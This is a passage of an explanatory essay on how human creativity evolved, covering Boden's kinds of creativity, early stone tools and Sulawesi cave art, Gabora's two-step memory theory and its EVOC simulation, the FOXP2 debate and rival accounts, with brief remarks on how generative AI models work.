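# How human creativity and forward-looking storytelling evolved, and what this implies about machine creativity

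## Creativity, stories and their earliest traces

Creativity is the ability to produce something new and valuable, such as a joke, a recipe, a proof or a better way of making a stone tool. Humans are far more creative than any other animal, and archaeologists, psychologists and philosophers have tried to explain how they became so. Most explanations break creativity into simpler abilities: recalling memories at will, imagining events that have not happened, pretending, telling stories and learning from others. Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, combines several of these in a theory that links the evolution of creativity to stories about the future, though other theories compete with hers. The subject now has practical importance because AI systems write stories, make pictures and prove theorems. If human creativity depends on particular evolved abilities,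 we can ask which of them these systems have and whether they need them.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists so widely define creativity by novelty and value that they call this the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Novelty alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters can be new. Philosophers argue more about value. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird think an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims before they suffer much, which makes it useless even to the torturer. Berys Gaut requires only that a creative thing be good of its kind, which would include a torture device that works but exclude this one. The value condition is hard to give up when studying machines, because a program that prints random letters can keep producing new strings indefinitely.

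An idea can be new to history or only to the person who produces it. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden describes a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is new to the girl, and Boden counts her remark as truly imaginative unless somebody had supplied her with its parts. Whatever is new to history is also new to its producer, so a psychologist who wants to know how ideas arise can leave the historical question aside. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner makes copying the test. By her account, Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz got there first, because Newton did not take it from him. That test is much harder to apply to a program whose training text probably included *Macbeth* and a good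 deal of commentary on it than to a girl who has not read the play.

Boden adds surprise to novelty and value, and she distinguishes three kinds of creativity by the surprise each produces. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor, as a newt, which worked because readers knew he was fond of newts. Boden argues that a combination has no point without some such link. Exploratory creativity stays within an existing style of thought, which she calls a conceptual space and which consists of a set of elements and rules for using them. A street artist who draws a new portrait of each tourist in the same style is exploring such a space. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. A limerick writer who tries the form in blank verse makes a small change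 of this kind. Arnold Schoenberg made a larger one when he gave up the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key.

The line between exploring and transforming is less sharp than it looks in these examples. Boden compares small changes of style to adding roof extensions in a village and large ones to re-routing the motorway, and many changes fall in between. Two critics who describe a style's rules differently may disagree about whether a given work broke them. She also thought that changing the rules was the easy part for a computer. By 2004, some programs already altered their own rules at random and produced images nobody had foreseen. A person still had to pick out the good ones, because nobody could state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to do it.

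Today's generative AI systems, which produce text, images, programs or proofs, learn their rules from existing examples. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text; the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. An image diffusion model trains on pictures to which software has added random noise, and learns to estimate that noise so that the software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the system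 starts from noise alone and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. Neither kind of model normally looks up a stored work and pastes in pieces of it, though both can reproduce training material closely. People disagree about whether these models do more than recombine existing elements in new arrangements.

### Two questions about origins

An evolutionary account of creativity has to explain both which capacities made it possible and why those capacities spread. These questions need separate answers. A larger memory might have let our ancestors imagine absent things as a side effect, with no benefit at first. Showing that storytellers had more children would not explain what a brain needs to tell a story.

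The second question is especially pressing for stories, because time spent imagining seems poorly used by an animal facing immediate dangers. *Stories in Action*, a review that takes up this puzzle, quotes the literary scholar Brian Boyd, whose proposal covers both capacities and benefits. The capacities he lists are the understanding of events, memory, imagination, language and an existing inclination to play. He argues that a need to pool information led to language and then quickly to narrative. Narrative let people learn more about one another than they could at first hand, which helped them cooperate and compete. He places fiction last in this sequence.

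Archaeology helps mostly with the first question. An object shows that its maker had the skills to make it, so its age gives the latest date by which those skills could have appeared. The skills may have existed long before without leaving durable traces, and the object seldom shows what its maker's group gained from them.

### Stone tools and ochre

The oldest known stone tools, 3.3 million years old, come from Lomekwi 3, a site in West Turkana, Kenya. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues reported them in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* (2015). The tools are much older than scholars had expected, since they had long supposed that the first toolmakers belonged to our own genus, *Homo*, and that the spread of savannah grassland prompted toolmaking. Nobody is sure who made them. Researchers most often name *Kenyanthropus platyops*, an extinct relative of humans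 known from the same area, but *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* also considers *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the fossil Lucy. Up to fifteen species of hominin (humans and their extinct relatives) overlap in time with the Oldowan, the long-lived tradition of simple flaked tools that came next.

After Lomekwi, toolmaking seems never to have lapsed. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* finds no real break in African toolmaking from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago, and attributes the apparent gaps at least partly to the limits of dating. It concludes that the drawbacks of making and using tools never wholly outweighed the benefits. This is good evidence that stone tools were useful but weak evidence of creativity, since a group can keep a useful skill going for a very long time without adding anything to it.

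Handaxes look more like a new idea. The maker flaked a stone on both faces, usually into a teardrop or an oval, and had to keep that shape in mind through a long series of blows. The earliest in East Africa are about 1.75 million years old, and archaeologists associate them with *Homo erectus*. *A marine isotope stage 11 coastal Acheulian workshop with associated wood* describes a dispute over when handaxes first appeared in southern Africa. One group of researchers dates them as early there as in the east, while another sees no definitive evidence before about 1.4 million years ago and distrusts the method behind the older dates, which estimates how long sediment has been buried. Handaxes kept much the same form for over a million years, which makes it hard to see them as the start of open-ended invention.

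Evidence that people did more than make tools builds up during the African Middle Stone Age, which began roughly 300,000 years ago. The Ancient Art Archive's *Questions About the World's Oldest Cave Art Dates* lists dates of more than 230,000 years ago for the use of red ochre, an iron-rich earth, 100,000 years ago for paint-making and 77,000 years ago for abstract engravings. Ochre also has practical uses, such as in glue, so a lump of it proves little by itself. The grid patterns that people in southern Africa cut into small pieces of ochre between about 100,000 and 75,000 years ago are harder to explain as practical, and they are the earliest widely accepted images made by our species.

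### The hand stencils of Sulawesi

In January 2026 a team from Indonesia and Australia announced in *Nature* that a hand stencil on Muna, an Indonesian island off southeastern Sulawesi, is at least 67,800 years old. The stencil is faint and surrounded by more recent paintings. Someone made it by pressing a hand against the rock and blowing pigment over it. Its fingertips are narrowed like claws, a shape known only from Sulawesi. The discoverers suggest in The Conversation's *Humanity's oldest known cave art has been discovered in Sulawesi* (2026) that the claws had to do with ideas about people and animals. A second stencil nearby is at least 60,900 years old, according to Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia*. The older stencil's minimum age is only about 1,100 years greater than that of the previous record holders, stencils in Spain that some researchers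 attribute to Neanderthals, as Arab News' *Archeologists discover world's oldest artwork in Indonesia's Sulawesi* reports.

These ages come from dating the mineral crust over the paint. Water seeping through limestone deposits calcite, which traps a little uranium, and the uranium decays into thorium at a known rate. The more thorium there is relative to uranium, the older the crust. The paint under it must be older. The calculation assumes nothing has entered or left the calcite since it formed. If water later washes out some of the uranium, the crust will appear older than it is.

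Georges Sauvet, a French specialist in prehistoric art, argues that this happens often in the thin crusts on painted walls. He wants a second dating method to confirm every such age, and told Live Science in *Scientists claimed the world's oldest rock art is 67,800 years old* that uranium dating on its own "is not acceptable". His strongest example is an older Sulawesi find, a painted pig at Leang Tedongnge, where four slices through the crust gave nearly the same age. Crust grows outward, so the slices nearest the paint should be the oldest. The similar ages could mean that the crust formed quickly, but Sauvet thinks it more likely that water leached the whole thickness evenly.

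The anthropologist John Hawks finds the dates credible. In *Rock art may be far older than modern humans in Sulawesi*, he points out that leaching from the outside would make the outer layers look older than the inner ones, and the Muna samples show no such reversal. This rules out uneven leaching, but not the even loss Sauvet describes, which would leave the layers in order. The dating team has a better reply. Its laser method maps uranium and thorium across a section of the crust, so the analysts can avoid altered zones. The team has also found very old ages in multiple caves over multiple field seasons, whereas the effects of leaching ought to vary from cave to cave. Without a second dating method the dispute will probably continue, though nobody involved doubts that the art is extremely old.

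Hawks instead questions who made the stencils. Stone tools at another Sulawesi site, Leang Bulu Bettue, follow one pattern from more than 130,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago, when a new tradition appears. He therefore treats the island's earlier inhabitants, possibly Denisovans (an extinct human group), as the default candidates. The discoverers credit *Homo sapiens*, partly because they treat the art itself as a sign that newcomers had arrived. That reasoning becomes circular if we then use the stencils to date our own species' creativity.

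### A pig and three figures

*Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* (Oktaviana, Joannes-Boyau and colleagues, 2024) describes a painting on the ceiling of another Sulawesi cave, Leang Karampuang, as the earliest known visual storytelling. No one claims that a hand stencil tells a story, but this painting shows three small human-like figures around a pig almost a metre long. One figure has both arms out and holds a rod. Another stands at the pig's snout with a stick that may touch the animal's throat, and the third hangs upside down with a hand reaching to the pig's head.

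They argue that the Karampuang figures are so close together, and in such poses, that a viewer can infer some interaction between them, and that this makes the panel a narrative. A viewer can work out at least part of a scene's story without help, but would need the painter, or someone else who knew the story, to explain a picture of a single pig. Another panel, at Leang Bulu' Sipong 4, is at least 48,000 years old and shows tiny figures with what look like spears or ropes among pigs and dwarf buffalo. Some of the figures seem to have animal features.

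The age of 51,200 years applies only to the figure at the snout. The crusts over the other two figures gave minimum ages of 44,000 and 18,700 years, and the crust over the pig gave 31,900. These dates are compatible, because a crust can start to grow over one part of a painting long after it has covered another, but they do not show that anyone painted the four together. Oktaviana and colleagues infer that from the shared red pigment, the similar style and the placing. João Zilhão, an archaeologist at the University of Lisbon, told DW, for *Oldest narrative cave art in the world found* (2024), that the team had no evidence of a single ensemble, and that the storytelling was in their paper and not in the art. Paul Pettitt of Durham University accepted the dating but called the narrative reading "a leap of faith" in an interview with CNN (2024); the images might be separate pictures that ended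 up side by side, and the supposed spears might be natural colouring in the rock.

Other specialists agree with the team. April Nowell of the University of Victoria told CNN that the scenes have a narrative quality and may be visual counterparts of spoken stories now lost. In DW, George Nash, an archaeologist at the University of Coimbra, compared the painting to a Christian cross, from which any believer can draw a complex story. But the comparison also counts against the team's reading, because someone who didn't already know the story could not recover it from the cross.

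It seems fair to read the Sulawesi paintings as showing people and animals interacting. The hunting panel supports this reading better than the pig painting at Karampuang, where even Oktaviana and colleagues find the actions hard to interpret. We can only guess whether the painters meant to show a sequence of events. A painted hunt could be a memory, a plan or a myth, so the caves offer no direct evidence of forward-looking storytelling, the telling of events that have not happened. The part-animal figures come closest, because if they have been identified correctly, somebody painted beings that nobody had ever seen. Adhi Agus Oktaviana remarks in Griffith University's *Cave painting in Indonesia is the oldest known picture story* (2024) that "words do not fossilise", and he thinks people told stories long before they painted any.

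### Sudden or gradual

For much of the twentieth century, accounts of how human creativity began focused on Europe, where painted caves, carved figurines and ornaments seemed to appear together about 40,000 years ago. Some writers called this a creative explosion. Richard Klein, an American archaeologist, proposed that a genetic change affecting the brain some 50,000 years ago had set it off.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this picture in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They found the supposed marks of the modern mind, including blades, bone tools, fishing, long-distance exchange and the use of pigment, in the African Middle Stone Age, tens of thousands of years before the European finds. The marks appeared at different times in places far apart. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people had developed modern behaviour gradually in Africa and later carried it elsewhere,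 and that the apparent explosion in Europe reflected their arrival there. The Sulawesi paintings fit this view if *Homo sapiens* made them. Preservation may also have exaggerated the European record. Pettitt suspects that early people in Africa and elsewhere often worked on bark and other materials that have rotted away.

More recent finds suggest that "gradual" is also too simple a description. In *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence region by region and found no steady build-up across the continent. Innovations appear in some regions but not others and sometimes disappear after a while, and there are long periods with little change. Scerri and Will explain this pattern mainly by the size of populations and the contact between them, and see no sign of a simple shift in the brain. This is a problem for theories that tie creativity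 to a change in the mind at a particular date, including Gabora's, which proposes two such changes.

Stone tools may show an older turning point. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) asked when people began to depend on cumulative culture, in which people improve on others' inventions over generations. They measured the complexity of toolmaking sequences across 3.3 million years, then used other primates' tools and toolmaking experiments to estimate how complex a sequence could get without inherited know-how. The ancient sequences clearly exceed that limit only after about 600,000 years ago, well before the oldest known *Homo sapiens*. The dependence could have begun earlier, because simple tools could also have been improving and most tools of wood or hide have not survived. The date also seems hard to reconcile with the review by Scerri and Will, who think that human populations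 took many more millennia to become large and connected enough for lasting accumulation. The two findings are compatible if people could build on one another's inventions for hundreds of thousands of years but kept losing them.

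## Gabora's two-step account of how human creativity began

Gabora proposes that the human ability to invent came from two changes in how our ancestors used memory. The first came with the larger brain of *Homo erectus*, around two million years ago, and let people remember things without a reminder. The second came perhaps 100,000 years ago and let them switch between free association and close analysis depending on the situation. Gabora and the anthropologist Cameron Smith give the fullest version of the theory in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* (2018). They call it speculative and support it with archaeology, research on memory and a computer simulation.

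### Recall without a reminder

The first step comes from the psychologist Merlin Donald's book *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991). Donald thought that *Homo habilis*, an early toolmaker, lived almost entirely in the present. It stored memories of events but could rarely recall one unless something in its surroundings prompted it. It could therefore hardly practise a skill, because practice means recalling the last attempt and changing something. Donald credited *Homo erectus* with a "self-triggered recall and rehearsal loop", which Gabora shortens to self-triggered recall. This is the ability to call up and rework a memory without a cue from the surroundings.

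Once memories can trigger one another, they can form chains. In chaining, one thought or action leads to the next, so simple ones build into complex ones. Donald thought this also made it possible to tell stories before there was language. Somebody who can recall a hunt at will can act it out in front of others, and can also act out one that has not happened yet. He called this kind of mind mimetic, from "mime". If he was right, forward-looking storytelling began in gesture, more than a million years before the oldest known cave paintings. This is hard to check. Gabora and Saberi (2011), in *An Agent-based Model of the Cognitive Mechanisms*, admit that recall of this kind would leave no detectable trace.

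Gabora tries to explain why a larger brain should make such recall possible, which Donald did not do. The brain of *Homo erectus* had a volume of about 1,000 cubic centimetres, a quarter more than that of *Homo habilis* and three-quarters of ours. In Gabora's account, each neuron responds to some small feature of experience, such as a line at a particular angle or a sound of a particular pitch, and the brain spreads each memory over many neurons. Two memories that share features therefore share neurons. A brain with more neurons available records events in finer detail, so its memories overlap more often than the coarse memories of a smaller brain, and each overlap can let one memory bring up another.

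Gabora and Smith illustrate this with a thorn. Imagine a hunter who once ran a thorn into his leg. A coarse memory of the accident might hold little more than the pain and the bush. A finer one also includes the features "pointed", "flesh" and "tear", which his memories of hunting include as well. Thinking about the hunt now activates some of the neurons that store the thorn wound, the thorn comes to mind, and he has the beginnings of an arrowhead. (Arrows came long after *Homo erectus*, so the example shows how the mechanism would work and is not a reconstruction of an actual invention.)

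Storage spread over many neurons and retrieval by content are both standard ideas in memory research, so the mechanism is reasonable. The link to brain size is much weaker, because nobody can measure how finely *Homo erectus* stored its memories, and the extra neurons might have served some other purpose. Overlap also explains only part of what Donald meant. It shows how a thought of hunting might happen to bring up a thorn, but Donald's loop was voluntary, and memories that trigger one another don't by themselves let a mind choose what to remember. Gabora and Smith accept that chimpanzees and other animals may chain actions together when they crack nuts, but think they do it too rarely, and in too few ways, to reach abstract thought. This makes the first step a matter of degree, which is hard to date from stone tools.

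### Contextual focus

Gabora calls the second step contextual focus, the ability to shift between free association and focused analysis as the situation demands. In her account, the shift changes how much of memory a thought activates. When attention is narrow, the idea of a tool might bring to mind only a handaxe, the most familiar tool, but when attention is wide, it might bring to mind anything within reach that would do the job. Narrow attention suits analysis because it excludes irrelevant features, while wide attention helps somebody who is stuck, because the solution may depend on a feature that normally doesn't matter.

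Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and credit the slow kind with our ability to reason about hypothetical things. Gabora and Smith instead distinguish association, which links things that tend to go together, from analysis, which traces causes. They regard association as the older mode. People can think about absent things in either mode, producing an argument when they analyze and a flight of fancy when they associate. *Homo erectus* could also associate, but had a less detailed memory to draw on.

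An analogy needs both modes. In *Exploring the Psychological Basis for Transitions in the Archaeological Record*, Gabora and Smith (2019) give the example of the word "sun". In the analytic mode it brings to mind the sun itself, while in the associative mode it may also bring to mind other sources of heat, or a person with a sunny disposition. Working out what the person and the sun have in common then requires narrowing attention again. In *Concept Combination and the Origins of Complex Cognition*, Gabora and Kitto (2013) imagine that cooking was discovered in a similar way. Early humans would have known that fire burned forests and so destroyed food. Combining the ideas of fire and food in a new way would have suggested that fire could also make inedible plants edible, which somebody then had to try out.

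Contextual focus leads less directly to storytelling. Gabora and Smith argue that people who could shift their attention could think of the same thing at several levels, as a deer, as an animal or as a set of legs, and that this created a need for names. In their account, language followed and let people turn their experiences into stories and parables. Donald had also placed such a change late in prehistory, when he thought people became capable of narrative myth. The theory is weakest in explaining storytelling, because the ability to widen and narrow attention accounts for neither the order of events in a story nor the decision to tell it to somebody.

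If everything reminds an animal of everything else, it will be slow to notice a predator, so loose association was of little use until people could reliably switch out of it. Gabora and Smith suggest that evolution needed a long time to tune this control, which might be why modern behaviour lagged behind modern anatomy. This is plausible, but it would fit a lag of almost any length. The proposed date of the second step has also changed. In 2012 and 2013, Gabora and her co-authors dated the burst of creativity it was meant to explain to about 50,000 years ago, and by 2018 she and Smith dated the onset of contextual focus to about 100,000 years ago.

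### A society of six-part bodies

Fossils and tools cannot show whether these two abilities would have had the effects Gabora expects, so she turned to simulation. EVOC ("Evolution of Culture") is a program in which simple agents invent postures and copy one another's. Gabora and Saberi used 100 agents on a grid that wraps round at the edges, so each has four neighbours. Each agent consists of a small neural network and a body with six parts: a head, two arms, two legs and hips. Each part can be up, down or neutral, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible postures.

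The agents start out motionless. In each round, an agent either invents or imitates. To invent, it gives each body part in its current posture a one-in-six chance of changing, so one part changes on average. The network biases the changes towards whatever has worked before, such as symmetrical movement. The agent adopts the new posture only if it scores higher than the old one. To imitate, the agent checks its neighbours in random order and copies the first one whose posture scores higher than its own. Agents neither die nor reproduce, so any improvement comes from invention and copying.

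In *A Computational Model of Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying Cultural Evolution*, Gabora, Chia and Firouzi (2013) score the postures against 45 templates. Each template specifies the position of some body parts and leaves the rest free. For example, one might require the left arm up, the right arm down and the hips neutral. A posture that fits this template earns three points, one for each specified part. A posture's total score is the sum of its points from every template it fits. Standing motionless scores 6. The templates represent whatever a culture happens to value, like the approved steps of a dance.

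With chaining switched on, an agent can string postures, now called sub-actions, into a longer action. The agent may keep adding sub-actions as long as the latest one differs from the one before in at least one body part and fits at least one template. An action's score is the score of its last sub-action plus the number of sub-actions. If the last one scores 14 and there are seven, the action scores 14 + 7 = 21.

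Contextual focus adjusts what Gabora and colleagues call the rate of creative change, the chance that any given body part changes during invention. Without contextual focus, the rate stays at one in six, or about 0.167. With it, the program changes the rate by −0.005 times the change in the agent's score. If the templates change and an action that used to score 14 now scores 6, the rate rises by −0.005 × −8 = 0.04. An agent at 0.167 would go to 0.207 and alter about 1.2 body parts per attempt instead of one. If its score later rose by ten points, the rate would fall by 0.05.

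At the start of a run there is no earlier score for comparison, so the program sets the rate to 0.8 to the power of the current score, which means that agents with higher scores change less. A motionless agent has a score of 6, so its rate is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, and it changes roughly 1.6 body parts at a time. An agent that began with a score of 14 would have a rate of 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.04, and would change a body part about once in four attempts.

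### What the simulation can prove

Gabora and colleagues averaged the results of 500 runs and switched to a new set of templates at round 50. The average score kept rising with chaining but soon levelled off without it. Agents also tried a greater variety of actions with chaining. Contextual focus raised the average further, but only at the start of a run and just after the templates changed. Gabora and Smith add that contextual focus had a negligible effect when chaining was off, which they take as a sign that chaining evolved first.

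The scoring puts a ceiling on the average for single postures but not for chained actions. The 729 postures must have a highest score, and the average can't rise further once every agent has reached it. If each extra sub-action earns a point, there is no highest score, and the average can keep rising for as long as the program runs. The same was true of Gabora and Saberi's first version, in which eight postures shared the top single-posture score of ten, but the average with chaining was almost 15 after 100 rounds.

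The extra sub-actions don't even have to be good ones. One of the 45 templates asks only for a neutral head. An agent that keeps its head still while it raises and lowers its left arm satisfies both conditions for adding a sub-action every time. Fifteen sub-actions of this sort, ending in the motionless posture, would score 6 + 15 = 21, exactly as much as the seven-part action that ends in a posture worth 14. In Gabora and Saberi's version, moving one arm back and forth was the only way to extend a chain. Gabora and Kitto defend this as a stand-in for the repeated motions of sawing, carving and weaving. But a carver's strokes are worth something because of what they do to the wood, and at some point another stroke spoils the work. EVOC has no such point. (Its published scores are also hard to check: Gabora and colleagues list a posture worth 14 among the best possible, yet in another example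 they give 31 points to a posture that is not on the list.)

EVOC also doesn't test whether a bigger brain improves recall. Gabora and Kitto acknowledge that they switched chaining on themselves and that it did not arise from how the agents stored memories. The neural network was the same size with and without chaining.

The result for contextual focus is more informative, because the scoring does not guarantee it. Larger changes could have wasted attempts, but they helped when the task was new, as Gabora had predicted. Still, ordinary search programs not meant to model thought also often gain from starting with large changes and then making smaller ones. The agents with contextual focus also began at a rate of 0.26, while Gabora and colleagues compared them with agents whose rate was fixed at 0.167. Part of the early lead may therefore come from the higher starting rate and not from any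 shifting. Runs with the rate fixed at 0.26 would separate the two effects.

The argument about which ability evolved first is weaker. With only 729 postures, agents find the good ones quickly however they search, so contextual focus adds little until chaining enlarges the space. An earlier EVOC experiment may even be evidence against the proposed order. Chrusch and Gabora (2014), in *A Tentative Role for FOXP2 in the Evolution of Dual Processing Modes*, describe it as showing that contextual focus raised the quality of actions and, in the long run, their variety, without mentioning chaining.

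The simulation also fits the archaeological record poorly on one important point. Agents with chaining alone improve without limit, but the handaxes of *Homo erectus* hardly changed, even though the theory holds that *Homo erectus* had chaining without contextual focus. Gabora and Smith do say that the first step allowed only minor modifications, which would fit the handaxes better, but their program did not produce that result. They claim only that the two abilities are a computationally feasible explanation of human culture. That is about right, although much of the feasibility comes from the rules they wrote into the program.

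### A program that painted Darwin

Gabora and DiPaola (2012), in *How Did Humans Become So Creative?*, tested contextual focus in a different way, with a program that makes portraits of Charles Darwin. The program starts with a population of small random programs that each compute a colour for every point of a picture. It scores the pictures, keeps and recombines the programs behind the best ones, alters them slightly and repeats. By default, resemblance to a portrait of Darwin makes up 80% of the score. The other 20% comes from three painterly rules about the composition of face and background, the harmony of warm and cool colours, and the balance between dominant and lesser tones.

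When the pictures stop improving, the program gives the painterly rules more weight than the likeness. It returns to 80/20 once pictures with a good likeness improve markedly. Gabora and DiPaola regard the 80/20 setting as analytic thought and the other as associative thought. They let the program run for thirty days without intervening, then framed a selection of the results and submitted them to galleries. Six major galleries and museums showed them, including the MIT Museum and the High Museum in Atlanta. Gabora and DiPaola report that most casual viewers assumed a person had made the pictures, and that people found them much more creative than those of an earlier version without contextual focus.

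Gabora and DiPaola overstate their case when they call this compelling evidence that contextual focus is effective. A controlled comparison would have shown viewers pictures from two versions of the program that differed only in whether the weighting could shift, without telling them which was which. The galleries received pictures from only one version, and a person had chosen which ones to send. Gabora and DiPaola concede that human bias entered at that stage. Curators may also have liked the pictures because of the colour rules, the choice of Darwin or the novelty of a computer that paints.

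The program also probably does not model contextual focus as the theory describes it. Gabora and Kitto acknowledge that it only shifts between two competing goals, likeness and painterly effect. It has no memory of experiences, so it cannot widen or narrow the region of memory it activates. A person also supplied the painterly rules, so the program did not have to discover what makes a portrait interesting, which Boden thought was the hard part for a computer.

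### The gene that was too old

Chrusch and Gabora proposed that contextual focus arose from a mutation in FOXP2, a gene that regulates the activity of other genes. In 2001, researchers found a faulty copy of FOXP2 in about half the members of a British family, all of whom had severe trouble speaking. Journalists and some scientists called it the language gene. Chrusch and Gabora thought its role was wider, because the affected family members also had mild difficulties unrelated to speech. The human version of the gene alters circuits in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to control movement and learning. Chrusch and Gabora suggested that this change let people vary how much of their memory a thought activates. The timing also seemed to fit, because geneticists had concluded that natural selection favoured changes in FOXP2 within the last 200,000 years.

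That conclusion came from only 20 people and a small part of the gene. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, repeated the analysis with hundreds of genomes from around the world. They used a statistic called Tajima's D, which becomes negative when a stretch of DNA has an excess of rare variants. Recent selection can cause this by removing older variants, but so can a population's history, so they compared FOXP2 with the rest of the genome. When they pooled everyone in roughly the original study's ratio of three non-Africans to one African, FOXP2 scored −1.305, which is in the lowest 5% of the genome and looks like selection. When they analyzed the two groups separately, the scores were an unremarkable −0.573 for Africans and −0.657 for non-Africans, which showed that the apparent selection had come from combining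 the groups.

The age of the mutations is an even bigger problem for Gabora's theory than the lack of selection. Two changes distinguish the human FOXP2 protein from the chimpanzee one, and Neanderthals and Denisovans had both. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, concludes that they were probably already present in our common ancestor with Neanderthals, at least 400,000 years ago. If these changes produced contextual focus, Neanderthals had it too, and our ancestors had it hundreds of thousands of years before the cultural change it is supposed to explain. A third change, in a part of the gene that does not code for protein, is absent in Neanderthals and for a time seemed a better candidate. But Atkinson and colleagues found that the older version still makes up 43% of copies among the Khomani San of South Africa, who are as modern as anyone else.

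The gene does affect the circuits that Chrusch and Gabora had in mind. *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions* reports that putting one of the two human changes into mice alters how readily connections weaken in part of the basal ganglia, while the other has no such effect. Mice with both changes also move faster from deliberate performance to habit in some learning tasks, but forming habits quickly is not the same as loosening one's associations.

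In their 2019 chapter, Gabora and Smith quote the reanalysis and then propose that "FOXP2 and/or its associates" made contextual focus possible. They also repeat that one FOXP2 mutation occurred within the last 100,000 years, which the Neanderthal evidence makes very hard to believe. The associates are more promising. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* finds that several genes linked to language impairment and dyslexia show signs of selection after our split from archaic humans. But those genes were chosen for their connection with speech and reading, so linking them to contextual focus would require separate evidence. Fisher warns against expecting any single gene to explain human origins. Gabora's second step doesn't depend on FOXP2, but without that gene she has no independent evidence for when the step happened.

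### Rival explanations

The archaeologist Steven Mithen also attributes modern creativity to a new ability to connect ideas. In *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996), he proposed that earlier humans had separate intelligences for nature, tools, social life and language, which later merged to produce what he calls cognitive fluidity. A part-human, part-animal figure on a cave wall would then combine knowledge of people with knowledge of animals. Gabora and Smith accept the idea of cognitive fluidity but reject the separate intelligences. In their view, fluidity comes naturally to anyone who can shift into a more associative mode of thought.

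Mithen's version has the advantage of predicting which combinations should be missing from the early record. He argued, for instance, that early humans rarely made tools of bone or antler because they thought about animals and toolmaking with different parts of the mind. That prediction could turn out wrong, and Gabora and Smith do list some bone and antler among the earliest implements. Contextual focus doesn't predict which combinations people should have been unable to make, so it is harder to disprove but less informative.

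The archaeologist Thomas Wynn and the psychologist Frederick Coolidge instead stress working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it despite distractions. They think a late genetic change enlarged it, and they look for evidence in tools such as traps and snares, which people have to plan before the animal appears. Gabora and Smith argue against a related proposal by the anthropologist Dwight Read. They imagine an ancestor with coarse memories who becomes able to think of two things at once, such as a thorn and the sun. Without detail, the ancestor would have no way to connect the two and would only be confused. A detailed memory of one thorn would be more useful, because it could bring other sharp things to mind.

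This is a good objection to putting larger working memory first, but it does not apply to Wynn and Coolidge. They place the enlargement late, when on Gabora's own account people had already had detailed memories for well over a million years. The two theories may even depend on each other, because a person testing a loose association has to keep the original problem in mind.

The linguist Noam Chomsky traces what sets humans apart to an operation he calls merge, which joins two elements into a unit that can itself be combined with others. "The" and "thorn" make "the thorn", which can then become part of "the thorn tore the flesh", and so on without limit. Gabora and Smith say that merge links things that are very similar or that occur together, while self-triggered recall can link things that share a single feature. Linguists don't normally understand merge this way. It joins "the" and "thorn"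 even though they are not alike, and whether or not one reminds anybody of the other. Merge concerns how a mind builds structures out of elements, while self-triggered recall concerns how an element comes to mind, so somebody telling a story would need both. Gabora and Smith are more convincing when they say that their account connects creativity to brain size and that merge does not.

Some explanations rely on population size rather than a late change in the mind. In the best-known model, published by Joseph Henrich in 2004, learners try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most fall short, but occasionally one does better. A large group has more learners, so it is more likely to include someone who surpasses the person they copied, whereas in a small group skills tend to decline. Henrich applied this to Tasmania, where people seem to have lost bone tools and other technology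 after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the idea to groups that exchange migrants. They estimated that Europe's population density when its creative explosion began was similar to sub-Saharan Africa's when modern behaviour first appeared there.

The evidence for this view is also disputed. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that, among recent hunter-gatherers, larger populations do not reliably have more complex tools. But population size and contact can explain the patchy African record that Scerri and Will describe, whereas contextual focus cannot, because people who stop making engravings have presumably not lost the ability to shift their attention. Gabora and Smith allow that neither of their steps produced modern behaviour immediately, so they could accept that small groups often failed to keep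 what creative individuals invented. But then the date at which such behaviour became common is weak evidence of when contextual focus evolved. EVOC could help here because its users can set the number of agents, which Gabora and Saberi kept at 100. A version in which copying sometimes failed would show how large a group has to be before chaining is beneficial.

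## Imagining the past and the future

Making a plan or a story takes more than recalling one memory after another, because both need an event in which somebody does things in a particular place and order. Psychologists call the ability to construct such events in the mind mental time travel. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, in *The evolution of foresight* (2007), describe it as reliving past events and "pre-living" future ones. They argue that it evolved because it helped animals prepare for the future, since remembering the past helps an animal survive only if it changes what the animal does next.

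Mental time travel draws on episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life. Semantic memory holds general knowledge. An amnesic patient known as K.C. could play chess and knew facts such as the difference between stalagmites and stalactites, but he could not recall learning any of it. According to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, he also seemed unable to imagine his own future. General knowledge is enough for some planning, since anyone who knows that deer drink at dusk can go to the water then. Episodic memory adds the details of particular occasions, but it is notoriously unreliable. Suddendorf and Corballis attribute this to its purpose, which they see as less to record the past than to provide a "vocabulary" for building future events. A somewhat inaccurate memory can still supply useful parts for that.

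### Planning tomorrow's hunt

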